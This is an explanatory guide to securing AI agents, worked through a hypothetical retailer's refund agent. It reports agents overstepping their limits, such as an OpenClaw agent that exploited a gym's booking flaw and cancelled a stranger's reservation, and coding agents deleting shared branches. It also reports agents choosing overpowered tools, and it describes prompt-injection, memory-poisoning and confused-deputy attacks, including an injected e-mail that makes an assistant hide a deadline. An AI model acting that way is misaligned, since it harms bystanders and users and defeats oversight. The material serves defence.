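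The retailer is in a better position because refund fraud is much more common than weapons research. Of its 10,000 refunds a month, 100 are wrongful. The agent's own errors account for 50 of these, and dishonest claims account for the other 50. A classifier with the same accuracy would catch 45 of the dishonest claims and raise about 10 false alarms. More than four in five alerts would be real, and one employee could check all 55 in a few days. A fraud classifier that accurate may be difficult to build, but the retailer has delivery records and refund histories, which the model's developer doesn't.

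### Restricted access, bans and threat reports

Some requests are dangerous from one person and useful from another. A security team that finds a flaw in its own software, for example, may need to prove that an attacker could exploit it before anyone will agree to fix it. Developers therefore check the identity and purpose of some users and give them access to capabilities withheld from the public.

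OpenAI's programme for security defenders is called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that require a working demonstration of a flaw, Astra completes 2.4% with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the figures are 7.4% and 76.9%, according to OpenAI. Legitimate defenders outside the programme therefore lose most of the model's value for this work. OpenAI is starting with a limited group of organisations, so a small security consultancy may have to wait.

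Vetting also makes approved accounts attractive to thieves, and OpenAI plans for the threat of trusted users' accounts being compromised. It applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, and refuses most requests from them that could serve either defence or attack. Users it wrongly classes as high-risk get a much less useful product.

Developers can ban accounts quickly and with little effort, but a banned user can open another account unless the developer checks identities. Banning a business can also affect customers who did nothing wrong. If the developer closed the retailer's account because one customer asked the refund agent for help with malware, all 10,000 refunds would stop. The retailer can reduce this risk by sending the developer a coded identifier for each customer, so that the developer can block only the person responsible.

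Threat reports are published accounts of misuse that a developer has found. They help other developers and potential victims look for the same methods, though new attackers can also learn the methods from them. To write these reports, investigators have to keep and read some users' conversations, so ordinary users lose some privacy. Developers can choose how long to keep data. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes to the policy that by April it had finished an internal report on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards.

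The best-known threat report is Anthropic's November 2025 account of an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. They posed as security testers and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. The agent did most of the work. Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts and notified affected organisations.

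The case is good evidence that capable attackers use general models in real operations, and that a developer can find them by looking at patterns across many requests. It also means that refusal training and classifiers failed for a while. But the case doesn't show how common such attacks are, because a developer can only report the ones it catches. It also doesn't show how much the agent helped, since nobody knows what the group would have achieved without it. Most of the evidence is in Anthropic's records, which outsiders can't check.

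Developers have since had to look beyond single conversations. In planning for Astra, OpenAI considers users who combine individually permitted steps across several sessions, accounts or products, and it now uses more context to monitor high-risk users.

### Disinformation

Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive. A competitor could ask a model for a thousand complaints about the retailer's shoes, each in a different voice. Refusals and classifiers work badly here because the text itself isn't dangerous, and a fake complaint about a broken heel can be identical to a real one. OpenAI's two-step misuse monitor covers only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so it doesn't check for this kind of content.

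The developer can look for suspicious behaviour instead, such as one account that asks for hundreds of reviews by different people. But novelists, advertisers and researchers also ask for text in many voices, and strict limits would hinder their work. The website that publishes the reviews can look for groups of accounts that post together. The retailer has the simplest control on its own site, where it can accept reviews only from people with an order number. That excludes people who received the shoes as a gift, and it does nothing about reviews on other sites.

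The effect of disinformation is also harder to measure than that of fraud. The retailer can add up its losses from false refund claims, but it cannot easily tell whether a thousand fake complaints persuaded many customers or none.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In their frameworks, developers treat weapons as the most serious misuse. Some of the best evidence on how much a model helps beginners with the laboratory work comes from a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It assigned 76 to use the internet without AI models, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025.

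Participants then worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in for a dangerous pathogen. They received objectives but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

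Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded, a difference well within what chance would produce. At growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers broke four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the step. When the researchers pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

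The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial measured what people could do in a laboratory, which a written test can't, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group was more or less able to begin with. The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models let a typical beginner complete this work easily. It does not rule out a smaller effect that would still matter for weapons. With only nine successes, the result for the main measure is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 250 people in each group, more than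 three times as many as took part.

The trial also can't show whether safeguards work, because the researchers used models with the safety classifiers switched off. Its results are closer to what a beginner might gain after bypassing those classifiers. It didn't test experts, teams or people with more than eight weeks to work. Models have improved since then, and OpenAI reports that Astra achieved the highest scores that the non-profit SecureBio had recorded on two written virology tests. But mid-2025 models also did well on written biology tests, and their users still struggled in the lab, so nobody can calculate from Astra's scores how the same 153 people would have done with its help.

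## Limiting what an agent can do

An agent can do harm even when its user is honest and nobody is attacking it. A classifier that looks for malicious requests won't help in these cases, so the organisation has to decide in advance which systems the agent can reach, how much it can do in them and who can stop it.

### How agents overstep without malice

In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that a man named Andrew had asked his AI assistant to get him into a morning class at his gym. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, with a model from Anthropic. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026), the assistant exploited a flaw in the booking software to reserve classes months ahead, which the gym doesn't allow.

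Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Andrew also asked the agent to move him up a waiting list. The agent discovered that the software let one user cancel another's reservation, and it tried this on the person at the top of the list, who lost their place. Andrew moved from fourth to third. He asked the agent to reverse the change, but it couldn't.

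The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treats the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. The details come from Andrew, and neither Anthropic nor the software's developer had responded to requests for comment when Engadget published its story. But the account is plausible, because he wanted a better place on the list, the software allowed the agent to get him one, and apparently nobody had told the agent to leave other people's bookings alone.

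Misread instructions cause similar trouble. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from an internal log of mishaps with the company's coding agent. One user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program). It issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

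Overly broad access makes such mistakes more damaging, and many agents use more access than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three tools with narrow powers and three with broad ones, any of which could do the job. Six models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of cases, while three did so in less than 10%.

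Technical faults made the choice of a powerful tool more likely. When the narrow tools failed temporarily, for instance with a connection error, GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 cases, but switched to one in 13 cases after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. The test is strict, because a switch counts as a violation if even one narrow tool remains untried, and newer models may do better. An organisation can still prevent such a switch by not giving the agent the powerful tool.

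### From a fixed workflow to wider autonomy

The simplest limit is not to use an agent. ASD's ACSC suggests that organisations consider reducing or eliminating low-value repetitive processes before automating them. The retailer's warehouse scanner could trigger a refund when a returned parcel arrives, without a model. For requests that come by e-mail, a model could fill in a form with the order number and the reason, and ordinary software could then check the return and pay the refund. The model wouldn't choose the steps, so it couldn't skip one. An agent is worth its extra risk only where the steps vary, for example when a customer has received one of the shoes she ordered and one from somebody else's order.

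If the retailer does use an agent, the next limit is least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the rule at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what goes into the request, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. A team that only trims the list of tools misses most of these. The refund agent needs the payment tool only after it has found a return, up to the price of that order, and to the card that paid for it. It needs to read orders but not change them, and it never needs a full card number.

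Caps limit the damage from mistakes that get through. On an average day, the agent pays about 333 refunds, worth 13,300 euros in total. Under a monthly cap of 500,000 euros, a faulty agent could pay out the full amount in one night. A daily cap of 20,000 euros would limit the loss to that sum and still leave room for a busy day. The retailer also needs a cap per order, or a customer could split one large claim into several small ones. After Christmas the daily cap might stop legitimate refunds, but those customers would only have to wait for a manager to raise it.

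Isolation confines an agent to an environment where it can reach only approved systems. IMDA recommends it particularly for high-risk tasks such as running code. The refund agent doesn't run code, so the retailer can simply block its network access to everything except the systems it uses. Isolation is harder to maintain for a coding agent because, as Anthropic points out, each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires network access weakens the isolation.

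Undoing an agent's actions and shutting it down can deal with the errors that remain. ASD's ACSC recommends being able to return an agent to an earlier version that worked, but doing so doesn't recover money the agent has already paid. The retailer could hold every refund for 24 hours before sending it to the bank, so that an employee could cancel a faulty batch, though customers would wait a day longer. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) warns that an agent that can disable its own off switch is not contained, so a separate system should control the switch. The retailer should also be able to stop payments while the agent continues to answer questions.

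An organisation can then give the agent more autonomy as evidence of its reliability accumulates. The refund agent could start by proposing refunds for an employee to check. At an error rate of 0.5%, 600 proposals would contain about three mistakes, which the retailer could study before any money left its account. If the employee found no mistakes, the true rate would probably be below 0.5%. An employee who can properly check 200 proposals a month would need three months to check all 600. The result would apply only to the kinds of refund in the sample, so it would not justify letting the agent change bank details. ASD's ACSC also recommends reducing an agent's access again when it fails.

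### Rules in software and instructions in a prompt

An organisation can put many of these limits either in the agent's instructions or in other software. An instruction never to refund more than 150 euros works only if the model follows it. If the payment system rejects larger refunds, the limit holds even when the model has misread the policy or a customer has persuaded it to make an exception.

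IMDA, which prefers limits outside the model, adds that instructions tend to differ between users, whereas an organisation can define a system rule once for everyone. Yang and colleagues found that prompts gave only limited protection against needless use of powerful tools after simpler tools had failed. Instructions are still useful for things like tone, and they can reduce how often an agent attempts forbidden actions. But if breaking a rule would cost a customer money, the retailer shouldn't rely on a prompt alone.

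Some limits can't be written as fixed rules. Software can compare an amount with a cap, but it can't easily determine whether a reply promises something the refund policy doesn't allow, or whether "please sort this out" authorises a refund. The only automated option in such cases is to have another model check the action.

Anthropic built a system to check its coding agent's actions. Fixed rules let through harmless actions, such as reading files, and a classifier examines riskier ones before they happen. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve a dangerous action. Its fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flags. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

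In Anthropic's tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

A check that misses one overstep in six is much better than none, but a poor substitute for a fixed rule where one is possible. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems. The retailer could use a model to check the wording of replies and have the payment system enforce the cap on refunds.

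### Giving the agent an identity

Other software can enforce an agent's limits only if it can identify which agent is making a request. If the refund agent uses a clerk's password, the payment system will let it do everything the clerk is allowed to do, and the log will attribute the agent's mistakes to the clerk. ASD's ACSC recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys. It warns against keys that several agents share or that never change, because an attacker who steals one can pose as a trusted agent.

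Besides naming an owner, the organisation has to record whether the agent is acting on its own or for a particular person. IMDA's rule of thumb is that a person can't give an agent more authority than she has. For example, a clerk who may not see payroll data shouldn't be able to get it by asking an agent. The agent's authority should also expire after a set time or at the end of the session, and the agent shouldn't be able to pass it on freely.

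Limiting what an agent can do is more complicated when it starts sub-agents. Suppose a refund agent starts a sub-agent to translate an e-mail from a customer in Portugal. The sub-agent needs the text of the e-mail for a few minutes and does not need the payment tool. The log should record which agent started the sub-agent, what the sub-agent was allowed to do and when its authority ended.

The main agent might also give a sub-agent a task that nobody authorised. The sub-agent receives its instructions as if they came from a user, so every task looks authorised to it. Anthropic's classifier checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the system can still compare it with the user's request. The classifier checks again when the results come back, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it. If it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning.

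Most identity systems are designed for one person with a fixed set of permissions, as IMDA notes, and work poorly for an agent that serves many people or creates its own sub-agents. NIST's concept paper on agent identity may lead to a demonstration of how existing standards could apply to agents, according to Pillsbury. For now, the retailer can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping sub-agents few and short-lived.

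### The confused deputy

An agent can have its own identity and still act for the wrong person. The Instagram attackers used Meta's support tool as a confused deputy, and the refund agent has the same weakness.

Suppose a fraudster e-mails the retailer, claiming to be a customer named Mrs Silva, and asks for her refunds to go to a new account. The fraudster has no access to her bank details, but the refund agent does. The agent treats the e-mail as genuine and sends the change to the customer database. The database confirms that the refund agent may change bank details and makes the change, without checking whether the person behind the request has any right to Mrs Silva's account.

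To fix this, the database has to check both the agent and the person. The agent could reply with a link to the retailer's login page. Once Mrs Silva logs in, the login system issues a pass that is valid for ten minutes and only for her account, and the agent has to attach it to its request. A fraudster might still fool the agent, but he couldn't get the pass without her password. The pass doesn't help if he has stolen the password, which is one reason to have an employee approve such changes as well. Requiring a login also adds a step for honest customers, who used to make these changes by e-mail.

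The fraud can be hard to find afterwards. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. If the retailer's log recorded both the agent and the person it was acting for, an investigator could at least see that one stranger was responsible for forty changes of bank details.

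### Limits at a bank, a payroll and a personal assistant

OCBC, the Singapore bank that owns Bank of Singapore, mainly limits its agents' autonomy. The agents that prepare memos on the sources of clients' wealth have separate, narrow tasks: extracting information, drafting and checking. Only a predefined workflow can start them. People check the results after the agents have assessed the income documents and again at the end. IMDA's account gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often the reviewers find mistakes.

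Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data privacy technology, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies the employee records the agent may use, the rates for mandatory contributions, the rules for expense claims and the maximum bank transfer, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin.

Salaries and account numbers stay inside a protected hardware environment. The agent receives only reference codes for employees and general reasons why something needs attention, so an attacker who tricks it can't make it reveal a salary. The hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and records any action the credential doesn't permit.

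This is the strictest of the three arrangements, but the hardware can only enforce the rules the director has written. If base salaries total 500,000 euros and the margin is 5%, up to 25,000 euros in false expense claims could fit under the maximum, provided they passed the rules for claims. The case also comes from a company with a product to sell, and IMDA doesn't report how many actions the system has blocked.

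OpenClaw has very few limits by default. It has the same privileges as the user account that installs it, so it can open any file the user can. In a shared chat channel, it may take instructions from any participant, who could then easily get it to misuse those privileges, a problem known as the "confused deputy". By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws related to OpenClaw, including over 100 rated high severity and over 10 rated critical.

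Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises users to run an agent on a separate device or cloud service, without administrator rights, and to divide the work among several agents with narrow roles. A software container alone may not isolate an agent well enough, because containers share parts of the underlying system and an agent can escape. Outgoing requests should pass through a proxy, an intermediary that controls which services the agent can contact. The agent shouldn't hold real passwords or keys. Instead, it should send a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential for that request.

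Most of these measures protect OpenClaw's owner, and few would have protected the stranger on the gym's waiting list. Andrew's agent made the cancellation through the booking service, which it needed to access to do its job. A proxy could have blocked cancellations of other people's bookings, but only if someone had thought to write that rule. Requiring human approval for irreversible actions would have helped only if the system had classified the cancellation as irreversible. The most reliable fix would have been for the gym's booking software to check whose reservation it was cancelling.

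### The refund agent's permissions

The retailer can now replace the short entry on permissions in its register with a full table:

| Tool or data | What the agent may do | Limits enforced by other software | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and returns | Read | Only orders linked to the sender's e-mail address | Access denied |
| Customer records | Read the name and e-mail address | No card or account numbers | Access denied |
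| Replies | Send | Only to the address on the account | A clerk replies |
| Refunds | Pay to the original card | Matching return; at most 150 euros and never more than the price; 20,000 euros a day in total; 24-hour hold | An employee decides |
| Bank details | Request a change | Customer must log in; agent can't edit the record | An employee approves or refuses |
| Store credit | Nothing | No tool | A clerk handles it |
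| Sub-agents | Start one to translate an e-mail | No other tools; ends after ten minutes | Request denied |
| Its own permissions, logs and off switch | Nothing | A separate system controls them | The owner asks the security team |

The checks are stricter when a fraudster could gain more. An ordinary refund doesn't require a login, because the money returns to the card used for the purchase and the reply goes to the address on the account. Someone who forged Mrs Silva's address would only cause her to receive a puzzling e-mail. A change of bank details sends money to a new account, so it requires both a login and an employee.

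The permissions should expire on 1 April 2027, six months after the last review, unless the head of customer service renews them. Without an expiry date, the agent could keep a permission long after people had forgotten why it needed it.

### What tight limits cost

Every limit removes some of the work an agent was deployed to do. Suppose an agent can issue refunds up to a cap, and employees check the larger ones. Each month, 200 refunds exceed 150 euros and 600 exceed 100 euros. One employee can check all the refunds above a 150-euro cap, but a 100-euro cap would require three. The extra 400 refunds average perhaps 120 euros. If one in a hundred is wrongful, the lower cap would prevent a loss of at most 480 euros a month, far less than the salaries of the two additional employees.

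Interruptions also slow down the people who work with agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that business users who replaced manual approvals with the automated check submit about 25% more code changes. This is the company's own figure, the teams that switched may already have been more productive, and more code changes do not necessarily mean more useful software.

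People also tend to switch off limits they find inconvenient. Many users of Anthropic's coding agent had set up blanket permissions to avoid repeated requests for approval, and some of these let the agent run any code. The automated check suspends the most dangerous of these permissions, because they would otherwise let the commands most likely to do damage bypass it. If people routinely get round a narrow permission, a slightly wider one that everyone respects may be safer.

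Fixed permissions work badly when tasks change. Suppose the retailer recalls a boot with a dangerous heel and tells customers to throw it away and claim a refund. Customers send nothing back, so the rule that requires a matching return blocks every honest claim for the boot. The retailer could add an exception for that model, limited to customers who bought it and ending after 60 days. Switching off the warehouse check entirely would also let through false claims for every other shoe.

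Some newer systems adjust permissions while the agent works. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes one that filters the available tools at each step and another that works out the necessary permissions from the user's request. The second could have allowed refunds for the boots without a special rule, but it must interpret the request correctly. It could grant the wrong permissions if the request is ambiguous, or more than the user intended if the request has been manipulated.

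Researchers also lack an agreed way to compare such systems. Counting only blocked attacks would favour a system that blocks everything, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users. The retailer can do the same by counting the legitimate refunds its limits stop each month and measuring how long those customers wait for their money.

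## Keeping inputs, outputs and records trustworthy

The refund agent can stay within every cap and still pay the wrong person if it relies on false information. Permissions limit the damage from false information but don't correct it. The retailer therefore also has to protect what the agent reads, check what it writes and keep a reliable record of its actions.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

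Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor to a website could type a command into the name box, and the database would run it. Programmers largely fixed this by writing the command in advance and leaving a gap that can hold only data, so the database treats whatever the visitor types as a name.

A language model has no such gap. The retailer's instructions, the customer's e-mail and the results from the agent's tools reach the model as one long sequence of text, and the model responds to all of it. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the deployer's instructions priority. This makes the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but clever wording can overcome this training.

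The problem is harder because the agent can't ignore every request in an e-mail. Its job includes acting on sentences such as "refund the brown pair, not the black one". A sentence claiming that a manager has waived the warehouse check looks much the same. The two differ in the writer's authority, which the agent can't verify from the text.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in a web page, file, e-mail or other material that the agent reads while working for someone else. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a phishing e-mail that causes an e-mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

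Attackers already try to inject instructions into AI agents through public posts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government, cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 injection attempts in 72 hours, including 60 copies of one post from a single account. The count does not show how many agents obeyed. The platform also let people edit existing posts without logging in, so a post could become malicious after somebody had checked it.

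### Poisoned memory, compromised tools and outdated documents

An attack can persist in an agent's memory after the original message is gone. Suppose a fraudster's e-mail falsely claims that he is exempt from the warehouse check, and the agent saves a note of this. When he sends an ordinary request a month later, the agent reads the note and treats the exemption as fact, even if the first e-mail has been deleted.

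The retailer can reduce this risk by letting the agent store only facts from the order and warehouse systems, each with its source and an expiry date. It should also keep each customer's notes separate. The drawback is that the agent won't retain some useful details, such as a customer's request for replies in Portuguese, unless somebody adds a field for them.

A compromised tool can mislead an agent by returning instructions along with its results, and a tool's description can also mislead the agent if it is false. According to ASD's ACSC, agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so malicious suppliers have a reason to write flattering ones.

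Google and several Singapore government agencies tested an agent that checks the safety of other companies' chatbots. IMDA reports that in some runs, a malicious chatbot told the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and it did. A list of approved sites would have blocked most of these visits. IMDA recommends a similar list for the servers that provide an agent's tools, though anyone using such a list would need to check a tool again whenever its supplier changes it.

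Outdated documents can cause an agent to give wrong answers even without an attacker. If the agent finds last year's refund policy and this year's in the same folder, it may follow either one, and its reply will sound just as confident when it picks the wrong one.

### Tracing an e-mail through the refund agent

When the retailer rated the agent's actions, it mapped the routes that untrusted data could take. Taint tracing can also follow this data while the agent runs. As Reid and colleagues describe it, the system tags each piece of data with its origin on arrival and keeps the tag through every later stage.

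Language models complicate this. Once a model has read an untrusted e-mail, nobody can tell which words shaped its output, so everything it writes has to carry the e-mail's tag. Every refund starts with an e-mail, which means that nearly everything the refund agent writes is untrusted. The tags are useful only if the payment system takes the facts that decide a payment from somewhere the e-mail can't reach:

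| Information | Origin | Tag | How the payment system uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | E-mail | Untrusted | Looks it up; rejects it unless the order belongs to the sender's address |
| Reason for the refund | E-mail | Untrusted | Files it as a comment |
| Claim that a manager waived the check | E-mail | Untrusted | Ignores it |
| Agent's note from an earlier exchange | Model, after reading an e-mail | Untrusted | Ignores it |
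| Return of the goods | Warehouse scan | Trusted | Requires it before paying |
| Price and original card | Order database | Trusted | Pays no more than the price, and only to that card |

The order number is the only item from the e-mail that affects the payment, and its field accepts only digits, so it can't be used to pass sentences to the next system. IMDA recommends strict formats like this for both tools and messages between agents.

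Tags are easy to lose when data is translated or copied. If a sub-agent translates a Portuguese e-mail, the translation is as untrusted as the original and needs the same tag. A warehouse clerk may copy a customer's handwritten note into the comments on a return, which brings the customer's words into a trusted database. The retailer should therefore tag individual fields instead of whole databases. A trusted tag shows only where data came from, so a record with that tag can still be false if, for example, a clerk scans the wrong parcel.

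For tasks that vary more, Reid and colleagues describe a system in which a planning agent writes the steps as a script instead of handling the data itself. Separate software runs the script, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks data from reaching unauthorised destinations. The retailer's fixed sequence of lookup, warehouse check and payment serves much the same purpose with a simpler design.

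Two simpler measures help a little. Software can strip invisible text from incoming messages, and a model with no tools can rephrase each message before the main agent reads it. Rephrasing can disrupt an attack that depends on exact wording, but a faithful rephrasing might preserve the false claim about the manager.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

In January 2025, NIST reported that newly devised attacks raised testers' success rate in hijacking an agent from 11% to 81%. The tested model is long out of date, but the jump shows why a good score against old attacks is poor evidence of safety.

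Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a much larger test, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer's screen. Each participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, and tried to trigger a particular harmful action.

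Most scenarios also required the agent to hide the attack. In one, a marketing e-mail contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would see a normal-looking list of urgent e-mails and miss the deadline.

Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers were not running out of effective attacks.

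These rates could overstate or understate how often real attacks would succeed. The participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas a real fraudster has to guess. But they could send only one message per attempt, and the count includes rough drafts never submitted for judging. The paper's authors include staff of several companies whose models were tested, though participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

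Later models do better. In July 2026, the security blog Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) published results from a benchmark of indirect attacks:

| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, so fifteen attempts made the attacker ten times as likely to succeed. If 100 fraudsters a month each sent the refund agent 15 e-mails as good as those in the benchmark, about two would succeed against Opus 5 and about twenty against GPT-5.6 Sol. With either model, the retailer needs a payment system that checks refunds independently of the agent.

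A model that resists attacks in one setting can fail in another. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as they carried out multi-step tasks in a browser. None of the 140 attempts worked, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. When the attacker instead hid instructions in a skill, an add-on that a coding agent loads for a task, the same models failed in up to 100% of cases. Saban concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly against the browser attacks that researchers study most.

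Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite weakness in Anthropic's tests, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at the attack failed. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. By Saban's method, the true attack success rate could still be nearly 3%, and the result comes from Anthropic's tests of its own software. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. None of these figures is a safe estimate for the refund agent, which reads e-mail and doesn't browse or write code.

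### Fabricated answers and automatic checks

A model can also produce false information from sound inputs. If the refund policy doesn't mention worn shoes, the model may invent a rule about them, because it generates text likely to follow the question whether or not it has the facts. NIST's Generative AI Profile recommends checking the sources and citations in a system's output, before release and during use, to catch such confabulation.

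Grounding reduces the problem. The system searches a set of approved documents, then gives the model the relevant passages with an instruction to answer only from them, or to decline if they don't contain the answer. Reid and colleagues found that some organisations combine this method with a fixed procedure for agents that answer customers. The model can still misread a passage or cite one that doesn't support its answer. Software can easily confirm that a cited paragraph exists, but a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the claim.

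Cyber Sierra, a Singapore compliance company, uses several such checks in TracyAI, an agentic system that fills in security questionnaires. These questionnaires often contain hundreds of repetitive questions about matters such as data protection and certificates. TracyAI searches earlier questionnaires, security policies and a folder of evidence, then drafts the answers. According to IMDA, it cut the work at a large financial institution in Hong Kong from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes.

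A second model checks whether each draft answers the question, whether the evidence supports it and whether it contains invented claims. Separate scores measure how closely the answer matches the retrieved passages and how relevant both are to the question. The agent then revises its draft. The system stops the agent if the draft hasn't passed both checks after three rounds.

Early in development, TracyAI gave wrong answers. Its document store held several versions of the same document, some of them expired, and earlier questionnaires relied on certificates that had since expired. Checking answers against the evidence offers weak protection here, because an answer drawn from an expired certificate will match that certificate.

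Cyber Sierra corrected the source material instead of adding another instruction for the agent. It organised the documents into a graph that links policies, certificates and other evidence, and labelled each document with details such as its version, expiry date, location and topic. Ordinary software now uses these labels to select current, relevant documents before passing them to the model. This is good evidence that some errors that appear to come from the model are caused by poorly organised documents. However, IMDA doesn't give an error rate from before or after the change, or say how long people spend checking the answers. Even a 1% error rate would leave three false statements about the bank's security in a questionnaire with 300 answers.

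The retailer should adapt this remedy with care. If it shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 on 1 November, a customer who bought shoes on 25 October may still have 30 days to return them, so deleting the old policy could produce a new error. The agent needs the policy that applied on the date of purchase, which ordinary software can select using the date in the order record.

Some output doesn't need a model. When the agent confirms a refund, software can insert the amount and date from the payment system once the payment has gone through. This prevents the model from confirming a refund that never happened, while still letting it write the apology.

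### Provenance marks on synthetic media

Customers can send the retailer fabricated content too, such as an AI-generated photo of a torn sole. A provenance mark records where a file came from and how people or software have changed it. NIST's profile suggests that organisations trace this history for digital content, and discusses watermarks, metadata and digital fingerprints as ways to do so.

C2PA is an open standard for signed metadata. The camera or editing program attaches a manifest that records how it made or changed the file, and signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can then check whether the file has been altered since it was signed. A watermark is a faint pattern in the image or sound itself, while a fingerprint is a code calculated from the file that people can look up in a register. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's framework, makes Monolith, an application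 that lets creators fingerprint their work, attach C2PA manifests and licences, and record all of it on a public blockchain.

Each method is easy to get around. A screenshot removes the manifest, heavy editing can destroy a watermark, and even small changes to a file can defeat a simple fingerprint. Most importantly, a missing mark proves nothing about where a file came from. If the retailer rejected every damage photo without a manifest, it would turn away many honest customers whose phones or e-mail programs don't preserve one.

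A valid mark doesn't prove the claim either, because a genuine photo may show somebody else's shoe. The retailer could use marks to decide which claims to examine first, and ask for the shoes themselves when a claim is large. The retailer can more easily mark its own material, so customers can tell a generated product image from a photograph.

### Records the agent can't change

When a refund goes wrong, the retailer needs to know what the agent read and did. If the agent can edit its own log, an attacker who hijacks it can erase the evidence, and the agent could also delete the log by mistake when asked to free up disk space. The agent therefore shouldn't write the main record. The payment system should log each request as it arrives, and the warehouse system should log each lookup, both in storage that the agent has no permission to change.

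An employee or intruder might still alter the log. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text, and it changes completely if anyone changes a single letter. The system calculates the hash of each log entry from the entry and the hash before it:

hash(n) = H(entry n, hash(n−1))

Altering the entry for one refund changes its hash and therefore every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the retailer should send the latest hash to a separate system every hour. An altered log would then not match the stored hash.

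Terminal 3's payroll agent has a log of this general kind. The protected hardware attests to the entries, and anyone investigating an incident can verify them mathematically. Entries for blocked actions can reveal attempted fraud even when no money moved.

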